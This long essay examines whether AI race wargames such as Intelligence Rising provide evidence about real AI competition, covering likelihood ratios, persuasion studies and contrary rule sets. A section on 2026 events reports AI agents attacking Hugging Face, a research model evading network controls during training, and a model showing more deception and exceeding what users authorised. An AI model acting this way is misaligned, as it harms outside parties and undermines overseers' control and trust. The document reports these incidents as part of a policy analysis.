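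The format may also affect how a game ends. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on military decisions by language models, draws on Emery's 2021 hypothesis that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames escalate more easily, even to nuclear use, because they hide the ethical costs of conflict. Intelligence Rising is less abstract because people argue around a table, but its players still experience a war partly as a change in a few scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were more engaged and creative in person than online, but didn't think this directly affected the stories. That is mildly reassuring, although both formats used the same rules.

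One of the designers' assumptions already looks wrong. The company teams in Intelligence Rising represented giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and startups appeared only as outside shocks. By 2024, the facilitators acknowledged that small startups were leading the development of the most innovative AI. They learned this by looking at the AI industry, and another 43 games wouldn't have revealed it because no team played a startup.

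### What the players decided for themselves

The claim that rules matter more than players is the easiest to dispute. The Chinese government and company teams usually acted together, though nobody told them to. Players who paused before reaching the most advanced AI often prevented a catastrophe. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, sometimes starting only midway through. If the rules had fixed the ending, none of these choices could have changed it.

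But these choices aren't equally informative. The blocs formed between governments and companies from the same country, so the sorting was easy. Players still had to assume that Tencent would follow Beijing's lead while Alphabet would want something in return for following Washington's. They probably got these assumptions from the news, so the blocs are evidence of what educated Western players expect.

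Pauses succeed partly because of the game's rules. A team makes a safety roll only when it deploys its most advanced AI, so a team that never deploys can't fail one, whatever anybody believes about AI. The players contributed the willingness to stop, which matters somewhat because some groups agreed to pause even though the written rules didn't reward it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many groups did so.

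They offer two explanations for the safety champions. The players may have been personally worried about AI, or a team may have been making a cynical bid for soft power. Given where the facilitators found their players, personal worry could easily be enough to explain them.

Information about the real world can enter a session through the designers, who put what they know into the rules, or through the players, who bring their own knowledge and habits. The players' contribution would be stronger evidence if they were less like the designers. For example, if shipping executives who had never thought about AI also raced to develop it, that result would be harder to dismiss.

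### No team waited

No team in the 43 games delayed deployment for safety reasons, even though the facilitators almost always offered that choice.

The teams' consistent refusal is a fairly solid finding about the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't give the exact number of offers, but if there were 35 and teams had an 8% chance of accepting each one, they would refuse all 35 only about one time in twenty. The true acceptance rate is therefore probably below 8%, assuming the facilitators remember correctly and the games were independent.

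It's much less clear what the refusals show about people. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win by building safe AI, so deploying improves its odds of winning even if it thinks its system has only a 5% chance of being safe.

The win conditions can't be the whole explanation, because they also applied in the middle of the game, when some players did pause. Players who pause then still have time to finish the safety research and win, but players on the last turn don't. This suggests that the finishing time matters more than the win conditions.

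The last choice also differs from the earlier pauses, which typically involved coordination between teams. The facilitator puts it to a single team, whose rivals may deploy on the same turn. If one of two teams waits, a good ending becomes more likely, but the other team gets the win. Players may also want to see the dice rolled, because it would be a letdown to go home after four hours without finding out whether the AI was safe.

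Some of these reasons would apply to real companies and some wouldn't. A real company also can't be sure that its rivals will wait, but it wouldn't deploy a dangerous system because a game session was about to end. The refusals can't show how much each reason contributed to the result, because every team that deployed had all of these reasons at once.

### How far one race should move anybody

A session's value as evidence depends on how often the game would produce a race if real governments and companies were prone to racing, divided by how often it would produce one if they weren't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for any AI game.

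Suppose the game shows racing 95% of the time if the world is race-prone and 90% of the time if it isn't. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely can picture 200 worlds, 100 of each kind, with one game played in each. The race-prone worlds produce 95 races and the others produce 90. Of those 185 races, 95 took place in race-prone worlds, so watching a race moves this person from 50% to 51%.

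Now suppose the game produces a race in 90% of race-prone worlds and 30% of the others. With 100 worlds of each kind, that makes 120 races, of which 90, or 75%, are in race-prone worlds. This game produces fewer races in race-prone worlds than the other game does, but it's much better evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 1.06. The improvement comes entirely from the lower rate of races in worlds that aren't race-prone, so a useful game has to be able to end without a race in those worlds.

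In the game with the weaker ratio, the sessions without a race are more informative than those with one. They happen 5% of the time in a race-prone world and 10% of the time otherwise, so seeing one should lower a 50% belief that the world is race-prone to 33%. A facilitator who writes up only the dramatic sessions would leave out the most useful data.

Intelligence Rising is hard to place. Its rules make every team use all its researchers every turn, and companies outpace governments unless the governments act early. This design would produce plenty of races in a calm world too. But players did sometimes pause, so the rules didn't guarantee a race. The likelihood ratio is probably a little above 1, which would make a race in the game weak evidence about the world.

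### Why 43 games are not 43 pieces of evidence

Weak evidence can add up. If each race multiplies the odds by 1.06, 43 races would seem to multiply them by about 10, raising a 50% belief to 91%.

The multiplication works only if the games are independent tests of the world, but these games shared their rules, three facilitators and much of their player pool. Running more sessions averages out lucky dice and eccentric presidents, but not the effects of whatever stays the same in every session.

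More races can even make a reader less confident that the world is race-prone. Suppose the reader starts at 50% and thinks there is an even chance that the rules force a race in every session, whatever the world is like. Otherwise, the game is the good one from the previous example, which produces a race 90% of the time if the world is race-prone and 30% of the time if it isn't. One race raises the reader's confidence to 59%, and three in a row raise it to 63%. It then falls to 57% after ten in a row and about 50% after 43, because a run that long is a sign that the rules are forcing the result. The real games' outcomes varied more than this, which counts in their favor.

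An adaptation of the AI Futures Project's exercise shows how repetition can impress people. Sentient Futures, an organization concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, gathered 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. They played governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and advocates in four rounds over three hours. Before Warsaw, the organizers had run the AI Futures exercise unchanged, then written an animal welfare scenario and tried it at another event.

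All the runs ended with the United States and China escalating towards war. One participant found it striking that both animal versions ended this way, but both were derived from the same exercise, which could explain the similarity. In the Warsaw game, the organizers also announced after the second round that American companies had developed AGI. Sentient Futures says that next time it would force more of the players' actions to be about animals instead of the AI race. Its organizers wanted a game about animal welfare and still got a race, which is some support for the view that rules and scenarios steer players.

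### What a race game can still show

Professional wargamers rarely claim to predict. In Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?*, Phillip Pournelle, a retired US Navy commander who designs wargames, says that a well-designed game predicts "'a' future, not 'the' future". In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2019) observes that it is widely accepted that war games aren't predictive. But he also calls the predictive value of what people learn from them critical, since most of these games concern the future.

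Rubel has a point. An official who spends money because of a game is relying on it to predict something, even if only that a danger justifies the spending. Designers who say their game is not a forecast but recommend policies based on it need to explain which part of the game supports those recommendations.

The record of prediction isn't encouraging. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) reviews declassified professional games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and finds significant errors. He still considers such games invaluable, which is consistent with those errors if the value of the games lies in something other than prediction.

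One session can show that a sequence of events is possible. In many games of Intelligence Rising, a team worked on its AI for several in-game years and then found, near the end, that a rival had stolen the research. Players hadn't secured their systems because they hadn't expected the theft. The game can't show how likely such a theft is, but a security expert can check whether each step could happen at a real company, and if they all could, it matters little that the sequence came from a game.

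A session can also expose a gap in a plan. In the Warsaw game, the US government froze or revoked the nonprofit status of some animal groups, and major funders stopped supporting others. A coalition that welfare and rights groups had formed earlier became essential. One participant thought the animal organizations had been "woefully underprepared" and doubted that anyone had done proper strategy work. A game can reveal that an organization has no plan for losing its nonprofit status even if the game's president behaves unrealistically.

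Other lessons from the same afternoon depend much more on the scenario. In the game, vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, until AGI made the strikers replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. Sentient Futures reports that tech workers' leverage "vanished at AGI", but the organizers decided when AGI would arrive and what it could do. They say the game is "not meant to be a prediction of the future", but they also advise the movement to prepare for workers displaced by AGI and for sudden donations from people enriched by it. That advice makes sense only if something like the scenario is likely enough to plan for.

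Finally, a game can surprise its builders. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, for example, grew more accepting of China winning an AI race. Their surprise is good evidence that nobody deliberately built that conclusion into the game. It is weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, because rules can have effects their designers never noticed, and in this game only the American government had to survive elections.

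The players' backgrounds also weaken the outcomes as evidence. Players on the Chinese government team tended to put safe AI first, so when China won, the teams had often also reduced the risks as far as possible. But the players came mostly from the United States and Europe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many were less comfortable playing China than playing Western roles, and that players who felt confident in a role may not have played it accurately. They were therefore often observing a Western idea of a careful Chinese government.

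Much of what changed was also a value judgement. The facilitators concluded that it would be far better for Western countries to lose a race and keep their autonomy than for the world to suffer a catastrophe. A person could reach that conclusion without playing, and it doesn't depend on how any session ended. The games seem to have led three people with strong Western commitments to take the question seriously, which is a real achievement but not evidence about China.

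### How Axios reported the games

In March 2025, Axios wrote in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition and unsafe AI. Under the heading "What they found", it quoted the designers as saying that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms".

In their table of recurring patterns, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that a race almost always develops between the companies "when all research is made public". The executive summary of their preprint leaves out that condition, and Axios quoted the summary's version. Readers of Axios therefore had no reason to ask what happens when companies keep their research secret, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues say real companies increasingly do.

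Axios reported that the simulations consisted of people around a table with cards and dice, and that the designers had grown more concerned about military action over time. It didn't mention that the designers had sped up AI progress in the game, or that they had set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A sentence about either would have helped readers judge the word "validates", which suggests a likelihood ratio well above 1.

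Ross Gruetzemacher made a stronger claim in the same Axios article, saying that a race depends heavily on who governs in Washington and that the events of early 2025 were confirming this. In the game, an election rule with a dice roll determines changes of power. Any support those events gave his claim came from American politics, and he could have made the same point without the game.

### The refusal to delay and the events of 2026

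In 2026, real companies faced something like the choice that no team in the 43 games had accepted. On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI describes this level as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. The company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required.

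Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It cited the evidence about Astra and a July incident in which its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

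On 20 September, another research model got around OpenAI's network controls during training and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after tightening security (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

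Meanwhile, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

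So a company in a fierce competition did hold back for safety, and anyone who had concluded from the games that competitors never do this was wrong. But the comparison is loose, mainly because the timescales differ. A turn in Intelligence Rising lasts two years, and a two-week pause is about 2% of that. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra arrived on 17 November, seven weeks after the company shelved version 6.1. A team that did the same in the game would appear on the board to have deployed on schedule.

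OpenAI also had another release ahead of it, so its decision was more like a pause in the middle of the game than a refusal on the last turn. This fits the idea that the game's finishing time explains much of what players did. It fits equally well with the idea that OpenAI had less at stake, since GPT-6.1 Astra was a product update, while the teams in the game held a technology that could transform the world.

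In the game, the safety roll happens when a team deploys, so waiting is safe as long as everyone waits. But OpenAI's incidents in July and September happened during testing and training, before any release. In Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), Anthropic says that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

Motives are harder to compare than dates, because a company has customers and journalists to worry about and the players in the games did not. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents both the training pauses and the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra as pacing for safety. That may well be true, but the company also had other reasons to act this way, since a model that misreports its own work is a poor product and looking careful helps a company under public scrutiny.

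Anthropic's behaviour is mixed. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A player of Intelligence Rising would find this familiar, since a company has less reason to promise to wait if it doubts its rivals will. Later in the year, however, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

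OpenAI said that pausing had made it less competitive, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Teams in Intelligence Rising face much the same situation every turn.

A closer test of the games' outcomes may be coming. In late November, Exame reported that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation. If one of them withholds its most powerful system, with no replacement due a few weeks later, it will have accepted a deal much closer to the one every team in the games turned down.

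## Do players come away persuaded?

Even a game that gives weak evidence about the world can change what its players believe about it. Suppose an official plays an AI race game in which a treaty collapses. She may understand that the game's rules made treaties fragile without believing that real treaties are fragile. If she does come to believe it, she may no longer believe it a few months later. Even if the belief lasts, she may never act on it, for example by advising her minister against a treaty.

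A game can affect what players understand, believe, remember and do, and it can have some of these effects without the others. A facilitator who listens to the debrief learns what players understood, and perhaps what they believe that evening, but not what they later remember or do.

### Understanding the argument

In *The Effect of Procedural Rhetoric and Narrative Content*, Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues (2025) concluded that a game's rules alone may not be enough for players to identify its argument, and that the story matters a lot in making the rules persuasive. They varied the rules and story of a board game about alcohol addiction separately, to test whether rules that carried an argument would make players feel more at risk and intend to behave differently. Their conclusion makes Rod Humble's decision to publish an explanation of *The Marriage* look sensible.

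AI race games add so much story to their rules that few players will miss the message. The facilitator's narration and the debrief also help players understand the game, but they make it hard to tell whether the rules or the facilitator's words changed anyone's mind.

### One game with strong and weak rules

To isolate the effect of rules, researchers have to change them and keep the rest of the game as similar as they can. Jacobs, Werning and colleagues (2021) did this with 241 people in *Procedural arguments of persuasive games*, starting from *My Cotton Picking Life*, a short game about forced labour in Uzbekistan. The game makes its argument through the deliberately dull task of picking cotton.

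The team made four versions of the game, each played by about 60 people. Two had a strong procedural argument and two had a weaker one, in which picking cotton gave players less to reflect on. In each pair, one version demanded more mental effort (a higher cognitive load).

Among other attitudes, the researchers measured how hard players thought picking cotton was. This attitude changed half as much with the weaker rules, which is fairly good evidence that rules can persuade, as Bogost claimed. But the pictures, the text and the topic itself could account for much of the remaining change.

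Jacobs and colleagues varied players' cognitive load to learn how rules persuade. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, people weigh an argument carefully when they have attention to spare, and otherwise rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's reputation. Busy people should therefore respond less to the difference between strong and weak arguments. The researchers found no sign that the busier players processed the message differently. Rules may persuade differently from spoken arguments, but with 60 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

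These results probably don't apply directly to games about an AI race, because players of the cotton game did a little of the tedious work they were forming a view about, while players of an AI game judge how governments behave by watching other players pretend to be governments.

Games also have to compete with cheaper ways of making a point. *Play to Win Over* describes an experiment that compared the original cotton game with a YouTube clip on the same topic, using questions that 237 people answered before and afterwards. Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary of Jacobs's doctoral research calls persuasive games "no miracle workers", but says they can adjust attitudes just as other media can. *The present of persuasion*, a review of such experiments, is more cautious. According to the review, some persuasive games worked, but the early experiments did not justify conclusions about games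 in general.

### When players are in control

*Spent* is an online game about poverty that an advertising agency designed in 2011, with advice from case workers and people living in homeless shelters. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who has to get through 30 days. If the car breaks down, for example, the player can pay for the repair and then fall short on the rent, or take the bus and lose a job for being late. The game's creators wanted players to feel more empathy for the poor and petitioned members of Congress to play.

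Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, suspected that the game might make players less sympathetic to poor people. A player who makes all the decisions may conclude that poor people also control what happens to them, and people tend to sympathize less with those they consider responsible for their own problems.

The first experiment randomly assigned 227 American adults to play *Spent*, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play an unrelated game about natural disasters. Playing took about 11 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their emotions, their beliefs about poverty, their warmth towards the poor and their support for four policies. The averages below are adjusted for gender, age, income and political views.

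| | Unrelated game | Played *Spent* | Watched *Spent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern (1–5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Belief that poor people control their poverty (1–6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth towards the poor (1–50) | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| Support for anti-poverty policies (1–6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Compared with the unrelated game, watching *Spent* made a statistically significant difference on all four measures, while playing it did so only for empathic concern. Roussos and Dovidio conclude that playing had no positive effect on attitudes towards the poor.

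These results don't establish that watching a game persuades people more than playing it. For attitudes and policy support, the researchers compared players and watchers only with the unrelated game, not with each other. The estimated effect on warmth ranges from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5 for playing, and from a gain of about 1 point to a gain of 7 for watching, so the two ranges overlap a good deal. The researchers also excluded everyone who had watched one of the four recordings, because it was much shorter than the others and had moved people less. That may have been reasonable, but dropping the least persuasive recording makes watching look more persuasive.

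This experiment didn't find the suspected mechanism either. Players felt more in control than watchers, but they were no more likely than people who played the unrelated game to think that the poor control their poverty. Players who finished the month, who had the most reason to feel capable, were if anything slightly more sympathetic.

The evidence that the game can backfire comes from a second experiment with 47 undergraduates. The students answered questions about meritocracy, the belief that effort and ability determine who succeeds, and at least a week later played either *Spent* or a game about recycling. *Spent* again made no overall difference to their attitudes. But among students sceptical of meritocracy, those who played *Spent* felt about 1.5 points colder towards the poor, on an 11-point scale, than those who played the recycling game. They also blamed poor people more for their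 poverty.

If that result is right, *Spent* alienated the players most likely to agree with it. But 47 people is a very small sample for comparing the effects of two games at different levels of belief, and the questions about meritocracy didn't measure belief in it very consistently. The result is best treated as a reason for designers to check whether their game backfires.

AI race games also give players a lot of control, so they could have the same problem. Designers usually want players to conclude that competition pushes even sensible leaders into a race. A player who comes within one dice roll of saving a treaty may instead conclude that a slightly better president would have saved it. Roussos and Dovidio suggest that a game could let players experience poverty's hardships without controlling them, but removing players' decisions from a role-play would leave little of the game.

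Other games about conflict have done better. Roussos and Dovidio cite studies in which Israeli Jews and Palestinians played an educational game about their own conflict and came away with a more nuanced understanding of it and warmer attitudes toward the other side. The game may have worked because it was meant more to inform players than to make them feel someone else's hardship.

### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

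*Video games and attitude change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on games that tell a story. Across 101 results, the average effect on explicit attitudes, the ones people report when asked, was 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average player ahead of about 59% of people who hadn't played, compared with 50% if the games had no effect. The average effect on implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from automatic reactions, was 0.36 standard deviations, based on only 18 results.

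Games seem to persuade people a little. Kolek and colleagues judged half of the studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful, but they found little sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

In the *Spent* experiment, playing the game raised warmth towards the poor by 1.9 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. That is close to the average effect of a game, but the experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

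A four-hour role-play could have a larger effect than an 11-minute browser game. In Kolek and colleagues' analysis, longer play and meaningful feedback on players' actions were each associated with larger changes in implicit attitudes. But a facilitated session differs from a video game in nearly every way, including the presence of other people in the room, so the average effect is only a rough guide to the effect of an AI race game.

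Kolek and three colleagues also ran an experiment with *Czechoslovakia 38–89: Borderlands*, a game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans after the Second World War, and found that some effects lasted. According to the results quoted in University XP's *can video games change attitudes towards history*, players became more critical of the expulsion compared with a control group, by 0.34 standard deviations in their general attitudes and 0.53 in more specific ones. When the researchers tested the players again later, the specific effect was still 0.44, but the general one had fallen to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant.

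An AI race game might have a similar effect. A player could remember for years that a rival stole her company's research, while her general sense of how dangerous AI is gradually returns to what it was before she played. Organizers who want to raise awareness of existential risk mostly want to change that general sense.

*Why are the Poor Poor and Why Does it Matter?* also describes a large experiment in which playing *Spent* shifted people's beliefs about poverty, with effects up to five months later. The same researchers found that a simple writing task about how circumstances can cause poverty led people to donate more to an organization that fights inequality. They turned to *Spent* because writing tasks aren't very engaging and can be hard to put into practice. That is a good reason to use a game even if games are no more persuasive than writing.

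### From belief to action

Players who change their minds don't necessarily act on it. In another experiment with *Spent*, players supported policies to help the poor more than a control group did, and gave marginally more to a charity, but were less likely to sign an online petition for a higher minimum wage. Perhaps some felt they had already done their part or doubted that a petition would help. The game would have looked more successful if the experiment had measured only opinions.

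The same belief about AI can justify opposite actions. Two officials might leave a session convinced that the United States and China are heading for an AI race. One might then draft a treaty to prevent it, while the other asks for more money to win it. The game would have persuaded both, but designers who fear a race would want only the first response.

Players could often draw an unintended lesson from a game in which treaties usually fail. The designers may want them to conclude that governments must start on treaties earlier and verify them better, but a busy official could more easily conclude that treaties don't work. That conclusion could make an AI race more likely, and asking players whether the session made them more worried about AI wouldn't show which lesson they drew.

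### What players and facilitators report

Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe that Intelligence Rising has effectively exposed players to the complexities and uncertainties of governing AI. They base this on facilitators' impressions, but announced that separate work led by Lara Mani would report evaluations conducted with participants. Participants' answers are a better source, because a facilitator who sees a lively debrief still doesn't know what people thought before they arrived.

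The facilitators describe changes in their own beliefs more fully than changes in their players'. They say running the games has made the uncertainty about AI more visceral, and that they swing between optimism and pessimism about the outcome. They also came to think that governments and AI companies must be very adaptable, because people's expectations of AI progress vary so much.

But the facilitators still find it hard to accept what it would mean for AI to keep advancing as fast as it does in their own game. When a real product brought a sudden leap with little warning, they weren't ready for it at a gut level, though they could reason their way to a new view and change their work to match. They had rehearsed fast progress for years, so a player who attends one session probably shouldn't expect to feel ready for it either.

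Several players of one early online session wrote about it afterwards. The American and Chinese teams spent years of game time building an agreement to stop most work on advanced AI. The American team agreed to ignore a small violation, and Alphabet then openly broke the agreement in a larger way. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters, the United States replied with nuclear weapons, and China ended up ruling the world.

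One of the American players was shaken by how easily he had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. He wrote that before the game he had never had a gut sense of how a few minutes of confusion could wreck an agreement. This is close to the reaction the designers hope for. But he had also noticed that under the rules either one team won or everyone lost, and he wanted a version in which all the teams could win together.

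The three players went through the same collapse but drew different lessons from it. One left with a warning about fragile agreements. The player who ran China came away with a rather cynical view of politics, thinking that politicians who hide their intentions and build up power in secret can get the better of those who openly mean well. The player who ran Alphabet mainly regretted having done his research in public, which is a lesson about how to play next time.

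Steven Adler wrote an essay titled *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. His account is thoughtful, but he had reviewed drafts of *AI 2027*, so we can't tell from it how the same session would affect someone who thought that scenario was nonsense.

### Why enthusiastic players prove little

People who spend an afternoon playing out an AI crisis usually have some interest in the subject already. A game that moves them might bore or annoy sceptics, who are less likely to come. The players who write essays about it afterwards are probably the ones it affected most.

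Many players also agree with the designers beforehand. Suppose nine of ten players say in a survey after a session that they worry about an AI race. If eight of those nine were already worried when they arrived, the game persuaded at most one player. Players who start out very worried also have little room to become more so, so even a quite persuasive game could show almost no effect on them.

Surveying players before and after a game helps show whether it persuaded them, but only if nothing else can explain the change. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that over the four years of games, players arrived knowing more and more about AI risk. ChatGPT came out during that time, and AI was often in the news. Someone who played in 2021 and was more worried by 2023 may have changed no more than someone who followed the news and never played.

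Shortening the gap between surveys to a single day rules out news as a cause of any change in players' views, but four hours of talking about AI with well-informed people could change minds even without a game. Players may also give the answers they think the facilitator wants, particularly if the facilitator collects the forms.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could begin with people who haven't chosen to play, such as students on a course where everyone takes part in an exercise. They would randomly assign some groups to the game and others to a seminar of the same length, with the same facilitator and the same facts about AI. If the players' beliefs changed more than the seminar groups', the difference would be due to the game rather than the news, the facts or the facilitator.

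A third set of groups could play the same game with one rule changed, much as Jacobs and colleagues weakened the cotton picking. For example, the researchers could let teams that wait on the last turn share a win. If players of both versions left equally convinced that companies can't resist a race, the rule about winning would have had little effect on that belief.

Researchers should measure each of the four effects separately. Right after the session, they could ask players what the game implied about treaties, and separately how likely they think a real treaty is to hold. They would repeat the second question six months later, before anyone in the seminar groups played the game. To measure action, they could offer all participants a small sum to give to organizations with different views on AI, or check later who had taken a course or a job in the field. Someone other than the facilitator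 should collect the data.

If an AI race game has the average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, researchers need about 270 people in the game and 270 in the seminar for an 80% chance of detecting it. But players in one session share a facilitator and a story, so their answers will resemble one another. If a tenth of the variation in answers lies between sessions, a study with groups of ten needs nearly twice as many people, about 520 in 52 sessions of each kind. Asking about beliefs beforehand could roughly halve that, but the study would still need about 52 sessions in total, more than the 43 that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in four years.

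A large effect would take far fewer sessions to detect. If the game moved players by 0.8 standard deviations, five or six sessions of each kind would probably be enough. Organizers who think their game transforms players could therefore check within a few months, using groups they were going to teach anyway.

Asking players for forecasts about the following year could also show whether they leave with more accurate beliefs or just different ones. They might be asked whether a leading company will delay a model for safety reasons, or whether two governments will sign an agreement on AI. If players forecast worse than people who attended the seminar instead, the game may have persuaded them of something false, which should worry its designers.

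## Testing the rules against contrary assumptions

Designers who worry that their game teaches something false can test it against a contrary rule set, a version of the game whose rules follow the assumptions of people who reject the designers' view. They can learn more from this version than from running the original again under the same rules, which can't settle whether its lesson is false.

If teams race under the designers' rules but not under their critics' rules, the rules probably explain the race. If teams race under both, even the critics have some reason to take the result seriously. Sessions under the critics' rules also help organizers estimate how often a game produces a race in a world that isn't prone to one, which they need to calculate the likelihood ratio. These sessions can't show which rules describe the real world. Elizabeth Magie's *The Landlord's Game* made a similar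 comparison possible, but she favoured one side and no landlord had a say in the rules.

### Listing what each rule claims

The designers start by writing down every rule and the claim it makes about the world. They should include the facilitators' habits, such as the extra checks an American government has to pass before it takes over a company. For Intelligence Rising, part of the list might look like this:

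| Rule | Claim about the world | Possible contrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| The technology tree leads to AGI | Today's methods lead to AGI if companies keep working | A hidden roll before play decides whether the tree stops short of AGI |
| Teams must assign all their talent every turn | AI advances whether or not anyone wants it to | Teams can leave talent idle |
| Teams win by safely deploying the most advanced AI or by getting far ahead on one power | Nobody gains by stopping | Teams that are at peace and haven't deployed at the end share a win |
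| Only the US team faces elections | Chinese policy is steadier than American policy | Both governments roll for a change of leader |
| Only the US government needs extra checks to take over a company | Beijing controls its companies more easily than Washington does | Both governments face the same checks |
| Each deployed system gets its own safety roll, and one failure spoils the ending | Rivals' systems fail independently, and nothing can contain an unsafe one | One roll covers all the systems |
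| Players know when the session will finish | None | After each turn, a die decides whether the game goes on |

The finishing time makes no claim about the world, but it belongs on the list because it affects what players do.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists the assumptions behind its mathematical model of two countries. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and both share the same beliefs about the benefits of being first and the risks of hurrying. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation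 becomes more stable.

They call the model "mathematically neutral". It may be neutral about whether countries should race, but it assumes that one country always gets AGI. A reader who doubts that AGI is coming can at least see which assumption to change, whereas most players of a tabletop exercise can't.

### Asking the critics to write the rules

The contrary rules in the table are only a first attempt. People who reject a claim should write the rule that replaces it, because designers can easily misjudge what their critics believe.

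A critic who rejects the technology tree could start from "Plateau", one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In this scenario, developers run out of high-quality data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks, and private money for giant data centres dries up. Talk of an arms race has largely faded by early 2027 because policymakers no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military edge.

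In a game whose technology tree always leads to AGI, players never pursue a technology that turns out to be impossible. A hidden roll before the first turn could change this by limiting how far the tree goes. Players wouldn't know about the limit, so they would have the same reasons to race as before. But some teams would spend several turns pursuing a technology they could never reach, and players could then discuss what those teams had given up to pursue it.

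CFG's plateau has two endings. In one, people have time to adapt to cheap, useful AI. In the other, one last enormous training run succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model openly, and a research collective removes that model's safeguards. Ransomware then cripples retailers and city governments. Critics who expect progress to stall can therefore still write a game in which much goes wrong. They would probably have to set the limit on AI capabilities higher than CFG did, since its plateau begins around 2026, the year OpenAI built a model with possibly critical cyber capabilities.

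The method behind CFG's scenarios also shows how many contrary rule sets are possible. CFG reduced the future of AI to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research as a whole at least three times faster. These have 512 possible combinations of answers, and CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't give AI such a high priority in that case. That judgement alone removes 128 combinations. Someone who thinks governments can race over a technology that disappoints them would restore those combinations.

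CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse mattered more for policy. That makes sense when the aim is to prepare governments for trouble, but it means that how often open models cause trouble in the scenarios partly reflects what CFG chose to include. The combinations that builders discard are a good place to look for contrary rules.

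Critics can also disagree about strategy. Sarah Kreps argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. A designer who agrees with her might let fast progress raise the game's stability score.

Some strategists expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, and they think this threat will deter such attempts. A game based on their view would make attacks on data centres easy and reliable, which would keep everyone cautious. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A designer who shares his view might give teams ways to reassure each other, and might make sabotage more likely to start a war than to prevent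 one.

### Three safety rules

Some rules can be tested with arithmetic alone. Suppose the players have made all their decisions, three companies have deployed advanced AI, and each system has a 70% chance of being safe. Only the safety rule can still affect the ending.

Intelligence Rising rolls separately for each system's safety, and a game ends badly if any system is unsafe. With three systems that each have a 30% chance of being unsafe, 34% of games end well under this rule. If the systems are so alike that they are either all safe or all unsafe, one roll decides the outcome and 70% of games end well. If one safe system can protect everyone from the others, a game ends badly only when all three are unsafe. This happens about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so about 97% of games end well.

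| Safety rule | Good endings with one deployer | Good endings with three deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe system is fatal | 70% | 34% |
| All systems share one safety result | 70% | 70% |
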